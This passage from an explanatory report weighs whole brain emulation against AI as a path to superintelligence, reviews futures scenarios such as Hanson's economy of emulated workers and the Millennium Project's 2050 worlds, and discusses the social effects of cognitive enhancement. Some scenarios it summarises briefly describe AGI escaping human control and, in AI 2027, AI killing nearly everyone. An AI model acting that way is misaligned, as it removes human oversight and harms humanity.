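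It may be possible to distil an emulation into a smaller network, since frontier models store a great deal of knowledge on fewer chips than an emulation would need. The author thinks distillation could probably reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts that it could capture how their beliefs and memories change over months. There would also be much less reason to trust a network that only imitated the emulation's behaviour, because it would simulate the person rather than emulate their brain.

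Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with people but not with AI, which would become cheaper at the same rate. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost per hour of an emulation working at five times human speed would fall from $8,000 to $200 in about 11 years. There is also little reason to expect a copied brain to be the most efficient design for doing science. Brains evolved under the limits of slow cells and a small energy supply, and much of the brain controls a body that the emulation wouldn't have.

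The high price makes an emulated workforce less plausible than a few emulated supervisors. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, which a large AI company could afford if it badly needed a trustworthy person who thought five times as fast as everyone else. For most supervision, though, the company could hire five people instead.

### Eth's ranking of the three paths

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the safety of emulation with that of AI that programmers build from scratch and neuromorphic AI, which only borrows ideas from the brain. Eth argues that safety depends on two effects. A more brain-like system has a messier design, so it is harder to give it chosen values, but a system that closely copies a particular person's brain already has that person's values.

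Expected safety therefore falls and then rises as AI becomes more similar to the brain. It is moderate for AI built from scratch, lowest for neuromorphic AI, and highest for emulation. Neuromorphic AI ranks last because it would have the brain's messiness without its compassion. Bostrom also considered it the most dangerous of the three.

The distinction between the first two paths is less clear than it was in 2017. AI built without copying the brain has turned out to be messy too, because developers train today's leading models as large networks rather than writing their inner workings by hand, and only partly understand the result. However, these models learn a lot about human values from human writing, although that doesn't mean they care about those values.

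Bostrom and Eth disagree about whether to build emulations before AI. Bostrom points out that AI would eventually become more powerful than emulations, so people who built emulations first would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that emulations could make the second transition safer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI built by ordinary people has a 20% chance. Building emulations first would lower the total risk only if it reduced the risk from AI to below about 16%.

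Eth gives several reasons to expect an improvement. Emulations could work on alignment faster than people and give an AI many more examples of human judgement to learn from. Public debate might also lead to unusually ethical people being scanned first. However, he relies partly on the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically run a thousand times faster than people. At five times human speed, their advantage would be much smaller. Eth also admits that once emulations became ordinary workers, market pressure would favour copying the most profitable people.

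### Brain research could produce AI first

Eth would speed up emulation research only if doing so did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. That condition may be hard to meet. Bostrom expected work on emulation to produce usable insights before a faithful copy, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* makes a similar argument about partial emulations. A partial emulation might be an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or an algorithm by which the cortex learns. AI developers could use either without reproducing anyone's memories or motives. The essay therefore predicts that emulation research will do harm until it succeeds completely, and that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad.

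Keeping the work secret would be difficult because the project would need many specialists for many years. Copying a brain without trying to understand it would not avoid the problem, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex. Using machine learning to fill in what scientists couldn't measure might make things worse. It is easier to train a network to be useful than to make it work like a person, so the result could be more capable but less human.

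Some investors already want to use the brain as a model for AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company hoping to build brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than language models. The round valued Flourish at $2.5 billion. Emulation research itself probably receives only tens of millions of dollars a year.

So far, though, AI has succeeded with little help from new neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists the main advances in deep learning and finds that only two drew heavily on brain research: the idea of an artificial neural network and a 1989 design for image recognition. It finds that neuroscience played no meaningful part in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward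 by about a day, or four days on the high estimate. If ordinary AI reaches AGI within a few years, neuromorphic AI will have little chance of getting there first.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* accepts that few ideas have flowed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists understand so far. A project close to emulating a person would have far more to offer AI developers than today's neuroscience does. This is a reasonable reply, but it applies to research much further along. Modest funding for brain mapping in 2026 seems unlikely to have much effect on AI.

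The danger would be greater if ordinary AI stalled. Developers would then look for things brains still did better, such as learning from a few examples. A moratorium on large training runs could have the same effect, because an efficient algorithm copied from the brain might need too little computing power for inspectors to notice. Unfortunately, emulation needs a long stall or a moratorium to arrive before AI.

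The effects may depend on which part of the brain researchers study. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, one reader distinguished the cortex, which does much of the learning, from the regions that produce innate drives. The reader thought that understanding those drives could help researchers give AI kind motives without making it much more capable. The regions that produce them contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten a year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. A wiring map would help them decide which groups to study first.

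The essay answered that funders have a poor record of telling safe projects from harmful ones. It also expressed doubt that work on drives alone could solve the hardest alignment problems, because such work avoids the question of how intelligence works. Even so, learning how people come to care about one another could be useful without solving alignment, and it is easier to defend on safety grounds than a project to copy the whole brain.

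### Would the copy stay trustworthy?

An emulation has human values only if it is accurate enough. Small chemical changes can noticeably alter a person. Common antidepressants affect how people process emotions, and some sedatives impair the formation of memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who could never stop taking such a drug. According to the memo, uploading could easily produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

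Eth is more hopeful because brains tolerate small disturbances. People can often still think and speak after losing a fair amount of brain tissue, but that damage is local, unlike an error in the learning rules.

Some errors might take months to appear. At five times human speed, an emulation could live through a year of testing in about ten weeks, for around $70 million. Testers could put different copies in different situations, compare their answers with ones the original person had recorded, and go back to the saved scan if something went wrong. Eth adds that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, but not in an unfamiliar kind of mind.

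The memo argues that AI systems would still be easier to trust, because researchers can inspect their internal states and will have put far more effort into aligning them. Inspection gives AI less of an advantage than this suggests, because an emulation's owners could also record its complete internal state, and the hard part in both cases is working out what the recorded data mean. Researchers do have more practice with AI models, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that this has not yet made AI reliably safe.

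Testing emulations also raises a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. With emulations these aims can conflict, because useful safety tests would involve deceiving, resetting and deleting copies, which might seriously wrong a conscious person. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable. Whoever controls the computer could stop, copy or edit them. Emulated people treated this way may have good reason to turn against their owners.

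Even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly with unusual power. The original person behaved well while living among colleagues and under laws, with limits on what one person could do. A fast, copied mind would have fewer of those limits and might feel cut off from everyone else. A thousand copies of one person would also share the same blind spots, so they could not check one another as well as a thousand different people could. Scanning people from varied backgrounds would help.

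Eth's best reply is that an untrustworthy emulation would be less dangerous than an untrustworthy AI. It would start with roughly human abilities, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. Its brain would also be hard to improve quickly, so others would have time to stop it. The hardware requirements strengthen this argument, since an emulation that needs 20,000 chips cannot easily hide or make a million copies of itself.

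These protections would weaken as the emulation improved itself into a superintelligence. Suppose it took 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of changing its values without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one such change would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An unmodified copy could examine each new version and reject any it disliked, which would catch some of the changes. But eventually the copy would be judging a mind far more intelligent than its own, the same difficulty people face with superintelligent AI.

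A less ambitious plan is to study an unenhanced emulation as a working example of human values. But researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and neither requires a fatal brain scan.

### What early funding would buy

Since AI would easily outperform emulations in an open race, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the value of early funding only for the case of a moratorium. In this case, AI reaches AGI, governments stop it from going further, and researchers use the existing AGI to build an emulation in about a year. Early funding matters only if it saves some time and the moratorium would have collapsed during the time saved. In symbols:

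chance that funding makes the difference ≈ e^(−*hT*) × (1 − e^(−*hΔ*))

Here *h* is the rate at which moratoriums collapse per month, *T* is the number of months needed to build an emulation, and *Δ* is the number of months funding saves. The first part is the chance that the moratorium lasts *T* months, and the second is the chance that it collapses in the next *Δ* months. The result is small if the moratorium is very stable, because emulations arrive in time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because they arrive too late even with the funding.

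The result is highest when the moratorium is expected to last as long as the work takes, or *h* = 1/*T*. It is then about *Δ*/(e*T*). The author guesses that $100 million would save 0.3 months, which gives 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Because the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable length, the author lowers this to 0.3% and multiplies it by three further numbers:

0.3% × 10% (emulations would be useful for safety) × 10% (governments would then agree to a moratorium) × 10 percentage points (reduction in existential risk) = 0.0003 percentage points

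That is about three chances in a million of preventing an existential catastrophe. The formula is sound enough, but all the numbers in this last calculation are guesses, as is the 0.3 months, which depends on how much of today's research an AGI would still find useful. Replacing both 10% probabilities with 30%, and 0.3% with 0.9%, would make the result 27 times as high, or about 0.008 percentage points. The author expects small grants to be better value, since $10 million might save half as much time as $100 million.

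The calculation also leaves out a moratorium or stall that begins before AGI. Researchers would then have to build emulations without AGI's help, which might take 20 years even if Schons's optimistic date is right. If a large programme saved two of those years, the same formula would give at most 24 ÷ (2.718 × 240), or 3.7%. The programme would cost far more than $100 million, and the field could not grow quickly, because fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation.

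Schons offers another reason to fund emulation research, arguing that emulations would be realistic and easy to manipulate, and therefore useful for studying disease and consciousness whether or not AI came first. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, treats the safety value of working on emulation as an open question on its page *Whole brain emulation*, and knew of nobody studying that question full time.

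## What futures have been drawn in which the routes combine?

While forecasters usually ask when a single technology will arrive, scenario writers describe worlds in which several arrive and affect one another. Their scenarios include people merging with AI, an economy run by copies of a few hundred minds, and societies divided between the enhanced and everyone else. In most of these futures AI comes first and enhancement follows, which fits events up to 2026. The most carefully argued one, Robin Hanson's economy of emulated workers, now looks unlikely because it requires emulation to arrive before AI.

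### What a scenario claims

In futures studies, a scenario is a consistent account of how the future might unfold, step by step. Its events need only fit together and be possible, whereas a forecast gives a date or probability that people can later check. People often write several scenarios at once, partly so that readers won't mistake any of them for a prediction.

Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a story needs ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, its overall chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even professionals overlook this. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations.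 The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

Some authors start from a panel of experts. In a Delphi survey, participants answer questions, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the think tank The Millennium Project, uses a version that stays open for weeks, so participants can change their answers at any time. Researchers first asked 55 AI leaders 22 questions about AGI. Then 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. Five authors then each wrote a scenario running to 2035. A panel can supply material and expose weak assumptions, but the authors still decide what happens in their scenarios.

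Other scenarios start from key uncertainties. Planners list the forces that matter to their question and pick two that are important and hard to predict. They combine two possible outcomes for each to get four worlds. They then work out how each world might come about and check whether their plans would succeed in all four.

A scenario can also describe a future that its author wants. Treder (2006), in *From Heaven to Doomsday*, sketched seven futures for the rest of the century, from a second Dark Age to a paradise of uploaded minds, and invited readers to choose one and try to bring it about. *AI 2040* similarly shows what might happen if governments followed its authors' advice.

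### Merging people with machines

The first major official vision of this kind was a 2002 US report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation. It followed a December 2001 workshop they helped to run on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The report argued that these four fields would merge because researchers in all of them were learning to work with matter at the molecular scale. Scientists who could build at that scale could make devices that worked inside cells and brains.

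The report listed 20 benefits that might arrive within 10 to 20 years, including fast connections between brains and machines, quicker learning for people of every background and ability, and easier communication across languages. The editors thought the result could be world peace and universal prosperity by the end of the century.

Those 20 years ended in 2022. Phones now translate speech and give most people immediate access to information, much as hoped in the report. But by 2022 fewer than a hundred people had ever received a brain implant for controlling a computer, all of them patients or research volunteers. Computing moved far ahead of the other three fields, and most of the benefits that arrived needed no change to anyone's body.

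In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil repeats his predictions from two decades earlier that AI will match human ability by 2029 and that people will have merged with it by 2045. During the 2030s, he expects microscopic robots to travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to additional artificial layers in the cloud. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex during evolution, which gave our ancestors new kinds of thought such as language. By 2045, he expects the connection to have increased human intelligence a millionfold. He also expects it to become cheap, as mobile phones did. Early phones were expensive and worked badly, but by the time they worked well, almost anyone could buy one.

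The AI half of this scenario is roughly on schedule. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has until 2029 to win a bet on a much harder test, which uses two-hour interviews.

The brain half of Kurzweil's forecast is far behind. The closest existing device is probably the Stentrode, which doctors thread through a vein until it lies beside the part of the brain that controls movement. It has 16 electrodes and needs a vein several millimetres wide. Kurzweil's robots would have to fit through capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre across, reach billions of neurons and send out what they recorded. Nobody has built anything like them, and his forecast requires them to be in use within 14 years.

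The merger also might not achieve what Kurzweil wants, which is for people to grow along with AI instead of competing with it. If intelligence increased a millionfold and the biological brain stayed the same, the brain would contribute only about a millionth of the total. It is unclear whether the result would be a greatly enhanced person or an AI attached to one. That depends on whether the person's wishes would still control what the larger system did.

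Treder's scenario "Uplift" is a slower version of the same idea. Around 2030, with help from friendly AI, a few volunteers receive memory implants and a direct connection to the internet. After two or three years of testing, millions of people a year can get both, and by 2100 more than half of the people on Earth have chosen to. An elected world council makes sure every country and class gets an equal share. Treder largely assumes this fair outcome, without explaining why governments or the rich would accept such a council.

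### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson first wrote about emulated workers in 1994 and described their society at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He makes one large assumption, that emulation becomes possible and fairly cheap before AI reaches human level, and then applies ordinary economics and social science. He can do so because emulations, which he calls "ems", are human minds with ordinary human motives.

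The most important step concerns wages. Someone deciding whether to run another copy of a worker would calculate:

profit from one more copy = value of its work − cost of running it

Suppose a copy of a good lawyer earns $200 an hour and costs $10 an hour in hardware and power. Running another copy makes $190 an hour, so people keep adding copies. Each one increases the supply of legal work and lowers its price a little, until the price reaches about $10 an hour and copying is no longer profitable. Wages for human workers rarely fall this far because raising and training a new person takes two decades, while an em can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it.

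Most people could refuse to be copied without changing the result, because a few very productive people who agreed could fill almost every job. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand originals. Many would be created for a few hours' work and then ended or retired to a slow, cheap computer. Ordinary people could not compete with workers who cost $10 an hour and think a thousand times faster.

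Growth would speed up for a related reason. Today's factories can produce more machines but not more workers, so labour limits growth. In an em economy, factories could produce everything that growth requires, including workers. Hanson thinks the economy might then double every month or so. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up by a factor of about 280 at the first transition and 60 at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, but the argument about factories doesn't depend on them.

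An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 83 years during each monthly doubling of the economy, so it might see less economic change in its lifetime than people do now. For everyone else the change would be sudden, because twelve doublings would make the economy 4,096 times larger in a year. In that time, $10,000 of assets that kept up with this growth would grow to about $41 million, while a person with no assets would have no income except charity or public support. How well humans did would therefore depend almost entirely on what they owned at the start. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

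The expected order of technologies, with emulation arriving before human-level AI, has not held. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and most said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries, leaving plenty of time for emulation. It was reasonable to ask specialists about their own subjects, but the method assumed that progress would continue at the same pace, and within a decade AI was moving much faster. Emulation would now also be too expensive, since an hour of emulated work would cost thousands of dollars and nobody would run even one emulated lawyer at that price.

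Hanson's reasoning about wages holds up better than his reasoning about timing, because AI is also easy to copy. If an AI could do everything a lawyer does, its owners would have the same reason to keep adding copies until the price of legal work fell to the cost of the computing. Growth could speed up in the same way if robots did the physical work. But the workers would not be people with memories, friends and a fear of death, so his detailed account of em society would not apply.

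### Three versions of 2050

The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) describe three worlds with similar technology and very different politics. In all three, AGI appears in the 2030s, meaning AI with a general ability to learn, reason and adapt. People also connect themselves to AI, and engineers design new organisms. The world has six billion workers in each case:

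| Billions of workers in 2050 | "It's Complicated" | "Political/Economic Turmoil" | "If Humans Were Free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In the informal economy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unemployed or between kinds of work | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In "It's Complicated", AI replaces most repetitive work but creates about as many jobs as it destroys. By the mid-2030s AGI learns faster than people can retrain, and unemployment rises again. New technology lowers the cost of living, so many governments can afford to pay everyone a basic income. About a billion people still fail to adjust. Many others try to merge with AI because they fear falling behind it.

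In "Political/Economic Turmoil", political leaders, caught up in short-term conflicts, fail to anticipate how fast AI and other technologies will make businesses obsolete. They later try public works programmes and an international body to regulate technology, but neither achieves much. Enthusiasts promise to make everyone an "augmented genius", overlooking that this would include criminals. In 2035 one man uses synthetic biology to kill more than 125 million people. People rich enough to pay for enhancement live apart from the poorer "naturals", and AGI escapes human control.

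"If Humans Were Free" combines the most routes. Lenses injected into the eyes keep people permanently online, which makes IQ tests pointless because anyone can look up the answers. Most children have used intelligence-raising systems by the age of ten. Genetic changes make people more compassionate and prevent the birth of criminal geniuses. Enhancement is voluntary and open to all, but people see it as the only way to keep up with AI, so refusing it would presumably put them at a disadvantage.

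The best and worst worlds have such similar technology that decisions made in the 2020s and 2030s explain most of the difference between them. In the best one, a movement to stop AGI fails but frightens developers into cooperating on safety. By late 2026 there had been a voluntary accord at the White House and calls for restraint, but nothing yet as strong as the cooperation in that scenario.

Some of the early steps are already wrong. "Political/Economic Turmoil" has average world unemployment passing 15 to 20% in the early 2020s, but the International Labour Organization put the real figure at about 5% in 2024. All three scenarios have AGI arriving in the 2030s, which still looks reasonable or even cautious, though the reasoning was partly mistaken. The Millennium Project expected a "Great Brain Race" between American, European and Chinese neuroscience programmes to help produce AGI. The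 European programme ended in 2023 without emulating a human brain, and AI has pulled ahead mostly by itself, with little contribution from any of these programmes to today's language models.

### Enhancement as a military race

In the past five years, official interest in enhancement has come largely from defence planners. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with German military planners, looks at how the technology might develop over 30 years. The planners expect human augmentation to converge with AI, sensors, new materials and nanotechnology, much as Roco and Bainbridge did. The report states that it represents the views of the two planning offices, not government policy. Work on the project began in 2019, according to the German partner's account, the Bundeswehr's *Human Augmentation*.

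The study offers a way of thinking about augmentation more than a story about a particular future, but a blog post from the same part of the armed forces suggests how competition could drive its adoption. UK Strategic Command (2021) compares augmentation to cyber warfare, where countries that use the technology have an advantage over those that "cannot or will not", and warns that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous. If other countries reason in the same way, each has a motive to enhance its soldiers before anyone has shown that the enhancements are useful. *Augmentation Nation* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines the strategic, operational and governance questions for the United States.

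So far this race is mostly hypothetical. Armies have long given pilots stimulants to keep them awake, but none is known to have put brain implants in healthy soldiers. Armies already use AI, however, to analyse images and guide weapons. If AI keeps its lead, an army might gain more from better software, or from machines that replace soldiers, than from enhancing its soldiers.

The newest general scenarios focus on AI. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, the other routes appear only after superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. In the other, people keep control and everyone has enough to live on, but wealth becomes far more unequal. In August, the Millennium Project (2026) released its five AGI scenarios, which run only to 2035, whereas its earlier scenarios ran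 to 2050. Its head, Jerome Glenn, and his colleagues write that AIs more capable than people may arrive within a few years.

### Who leads and who benefits

The scenarios differ most on which technology leads and how widely people share the benefits, so it is useful to sort them by these two differences. Another scenario to include comes from *Remaking Eden* (1997), in which the biologist Lee Silver imagined an America in 2350 where a genetically enhanced class, a tenth of the population, controls the economy and the unenhanced "Naturals" do low-paid work.

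| Leading technology | Widely shared | Narrowly shared |
|---|---|---|
| AI, followed by enhancement | Kurzweil's merger; "Uplift"; "If Humans Were Free" | "Political/Economic Turmoil" |
| Brain interfaces and other enhancement of living people | Roco and Bainbridge's converging technologies | The military race |
| Genetic enhancement | *empty* | Silver's divided America |
| Emulation | Treder's "Nirvana", where billions choose uploading | Hanson's emulated workers |

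"It's Complicated" and the better ending of *AI 2027* fall between the columns. Hanson's place in the right-hand column is also debatable, since people with assets would become very rich.

Only the top row fits the order in which the technologies are now developing. The other three need AI to stall or stop, or at least to remain one tool among many, and only Hanson argues for such a delay in any detail. In Silver's America, genetics has 350 years to transform society and AI never overtakes it. If AI research did stall, interfaces and genetics would have time to develop, and the lower rows would deserve much more attention.

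The empty cell matters because some people are asking governments to pursue the future it represents. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI and then make some researchers more intelligent, and Benson-Tilsen wants genetic enhancement to be available to everyone. Their essays argue for these policies but do not describe the decades that would follow. A proper scenario would have to explain how the halt survived several changes of government, who received the treatment first, and what happened when the first enhanced children turned 25 and some wanted to work on AI. Writing one would be an easy way to find weak points in the plan.

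In another missing future, AI leads and hardly anyone bothers with enhancement. The writers in the top row assume that people will want to keep up with machines. But people with good AI assistants might decide that brain surgery isn't worth the risk, just as most chess players accept that computers are better and keep playing.

### Are these futures only wishes?

Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, argues that much futurist writing is closer to faith than to analysis. He says futurists promise superintelligence, superhuman bodies and unlimited wealth, and are not discouraged when earlier promises fail. Nuclear power was supposed to be too cheap to meter. Automation was supposed to give everyone more leisure, but most of the gains went to the rich.

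His more precise objection is that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular tools that help some people and may harm others. The word "enhancement" hides the same problem. Someone has to decide which ability to improve, for whose benefit and what to sacrifice for it, and people disagree about all of these. A training programme that raises exam results may leave students less curious, and calling it an enhancement assumes that the change is an improvement overall. The objection applies well to Treder's world council and to the universal enhancement in "If Humans Were Free", where nearly everyone agrees on what a better mind would be.

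Carrico also mocked the belief that faster chips would inevitably lead to superintelligent AI. He thought they were no more likely to produce it soon than piles of sand or abacuses. The comparison now looks wrong, because extra computing power became one of the main ingredients of modern AI. But he was right that chips alone would do nothing. Researchers had to invent new methods, and companies chose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Because people can choose differently, a future can arrive when predicted without having been inevitable.

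The futures researcher Jennifer Gidley objects to what these writers want. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Contrasting Human Futures* (2017), she contrasts "technotopian" futures, in which machines and genetic changes improve people, with "human-centred" futures, in which people develop through education, culture and care for the planet. She admits she is deliberately simplifying. She borrows the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's warning that every technological extension of a human ability is also an amputation, as when people who drive everywhere stop walking.

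Some recent evidence supports this. In 2025 doctors in Poland reported that after clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the colon, experienced doctors working without it found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

Gidley's predictions about AI have done much worse. She wrote that enthusiasm for it might soon collapse into a fifth "AI winter", and called machine superintelligence a science-fiction idea. Researchers at Google had introduced the transformer three months earlier. She also argued that machines could not reach the most mature forms of human reasoning, such as weighing conflicting perspectives. Current models are weak at tasks that need judgement, which supports her a little, though that weakness may not last. Her evidence for untapped human powers is not strong either. It includes an archive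 of 10,000 studies of unusual people, including mystics and elite athletes, which cannot show what education would do for most people.

In 2004, a group of experts advising the European Commission offered a middle way in reply to Roco and Bainbridge. They preferred engineering *for* the mind, which gives people better tools and surroundings, to engineering *of* the mind, which changes the brain. Without anyone having planned it, the world of 2026 looks more like the European version, with AI widely available on phones and very few implants.

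Defenders of scenarios have a good answer to complaints about failed predictions, which is that a scenario can be useful without coming true. In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Shell wrote several, including one in which oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices. When prices rose fourfold in 1973 and 1974, Shell's managers had already considered how to respond. (Much of this history comes from Shell's own planners, who had reason to tell it well.)

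The futures in the grid can test plans in the same way. A government that pays for pensions by taxing wages would run short of money in Hanson's economy, where human wages collapse, and in "Political/Economic Turmoil", where two-thirds of workers are unemployed or in the informal economy. In "If Humans Were Free", governments avoid the problem by funding basic income without taxing wages. On average, 20% of the money comes from closing tax havens, 12% from a sales tax and 11% from licensing and taxing robots. The three worlds have little else in common and probably none of them will exist, but they all show the same weakness in the pension plan.

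This defence doesn't cover a scenario that people use as a goal. Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, interviewed supporters of radical enhancement as well as engineers and scientists. She argues that such visions influence what researchers work on and what investors fund, even when critics dismiss them as speculation. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for, and he later co-founded Merge Labs to develop brain interfaces.

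## What would widespread cognitive enhancement do to society?

Widespread cognitive enhancement would probably make a society somewhat richer and more inventive, but each buyer would lose part of the benefit once everyone else had bought it too. The effect on equality depends mainly on how many people use it, and the worst outcome may be that only a tenth of families do. All this assumes that people can still earn a good living from their abilities. If AI stays ahead, that may no longer be true by the time today's selected embryos are old enough to work.

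### A race for 100 places

A place at a famous university is partly a positional good, something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. Suppose 1,000 equally able applicants compete for 100 places, each worth $200,000 to the recipient. An enhancement costs $5,000 and roughly doubles an applicant's chances against unenhanced rivals. The table shows one applicant's case.

| Who buys the enhancement | Applicant's chance of a place | Expected value of the place, minus any cost |
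|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $20,000 |
| Only this applicant | 20% | $35,000 |
| Everyone except this applicant | 5% | $10,000 |
| Everyone | 10% | $15,000 |

Buying is the better choice for each applicant whatever the others do, so everyone buys. Together they spend $5 million, but there are still only 100 places, so each applicant ends up $5,000 worse off than if nobody had bought.

The example leaves out what the students can do with better minds after they arrive. An engineer who designs safer bridges doesn't need anyone else to be a worse engineer, and the people who cross the bridges benefit too. If these benefits exceed $5,000 per applicant, universal enhancement leaves the group better off. Some abilities become more valuable as they spread. The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives the example of literacy, since writing is more useful when other people can read.

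In *The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (2011), Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement could bring large benefits, including smaller losses, higher individual earnings and gains to society as a whole. Most real enhancements would bring both positional and wider benefits, so the balance between them matters more than whether either exists.

### Does one person's ability benefit others?

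The best evidence concerns individual earnings. In *Smart Policy*, Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache cite a study in which each extra IQ point was associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. At those rates, the 7 points that embryo selection might add would raise men's income by about 16% and women's by about 28%. But the study compared different people, and those with higher scores also tend to have richer parents and better health. In 2007 the economist Jay Zagorsky adjusted for several such differences among Americans in their forties and found that each point was associated with an extra $234 to $616 a year, or roughly 1% of income.

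Iodine provides better evidence of cause and effect. A shortage of iodine during pregnancy harms the baby's brain, and American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born before and after that date in places with more or less natural iodine. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Another group of economists found that it raised later incomes by about 11%, mainly among women. Iodine affects more than intelligence, though, and correcting a deficiency may help more than enhancing a healthy brain.

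Studies of earnings also can't separate wider benefits from positional ones. A woman who earned more because of iodised salt may have taken a job that somebody else would have had. Inventions are a better test because other people can use them. In Finland, economists linked patents to the intelligence tests that men take on entering the army, and found that high scorers were much more likely to become inventors. American research on patents found the same for children with high maths scores, but children from the richest 1% of families were also ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Early test scores explained less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer homes, so a country could have many more inventors without raising anyone's IQ.

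Comparisons between countries suggest much larger benefits for the economy as a whole. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann studied 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that where pupils scored one standard deviation higher in maths and science, the economy grew about 2 percentage points faster each year. If a 7-point rise in IQ improved those skills in proportion, growth would rise by about 0.9 points a year, and after 40 years the economy would be around 45% larger than it would otherwise have been. Zagorsky's figures, by contrast, imply a one-off gain of about 7% in each person's earnings.

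The difference might consist of benefits to other people, such as new technology and better-run institutions. But countries with good schools also tend to have good courts and stable governments, and growth pays for better schools. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule this out in several ways, such as comparing immigrants to the United States who went to school in their home countries with those who went to school after arriving. Still, fifty countries are too few to settle the question. Ability very probably raises what a person earns and probably benefits others, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the benefit to others.

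### Would enhancement widen inequality?

Sandberg and Savulescu call inequality the strongest objection to any enhancement technology. Rich families would buy it first, and their children would earn more and could then buy a better version for their own children. In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, Veit (2018) replies that enhancement need not increase inequality, that its benefits might outweigh the harm if it did, and that widening access might still be a better response than prohibition.

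His first reply relies partly on modafinil, which seems to help people with lower ability more than those with higher ability. If everyone took such a drug, the gap between them would narrow. Embryo selection doesn't work this way, because it gives less able parents no extra benefit. Not all drugs do either. Gyngell and Easteal note in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement* that caffeine affects people differently depending on their genes, speeding up some people who already have fast reactions and doing little for some who are slow.

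Veit also expects banks to lend for any enhancement that reliably raises earnings, much as they lend for education. This might work for adults, but with an embryo, the parents would take on the debt and the child would receive the earnings 25 years later.

Veit's best argument is that education raises the same problem. Rich children get better schooling, and governments respond by paying for schools and helping poorer pupils rather than by banning schools. However, he defends only enhancements that improve a person's life, and he deliberately leaves general intelligence off his list of examples, which includes memory, patience and self-control. He worries that more intelligence may have drawbacks beyond a certain point. His argument therefore supports the sale of intelligence enhancements less than it first appears to.

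Falling prices would help somewhat. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. But embryo selection also requires IVF, which depends on skilled staff and hasn't become cheaper in the same way. Even so, a rich country could afford to provide it. At $20,000 per baby, covering the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost $72 billion, or about 8% of what the country spends on public schools. The larger obstacle is that women would have to go through hormone injections and egg collection, and many who can conceive without IVF would refuse even if it were free.

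Even if treatment were free, people without European ancestry would benefit less, because polygenic scores work less well for them. A public programme that began with today's scores would widen a gap between groups while nominally offering everyone the same thing.

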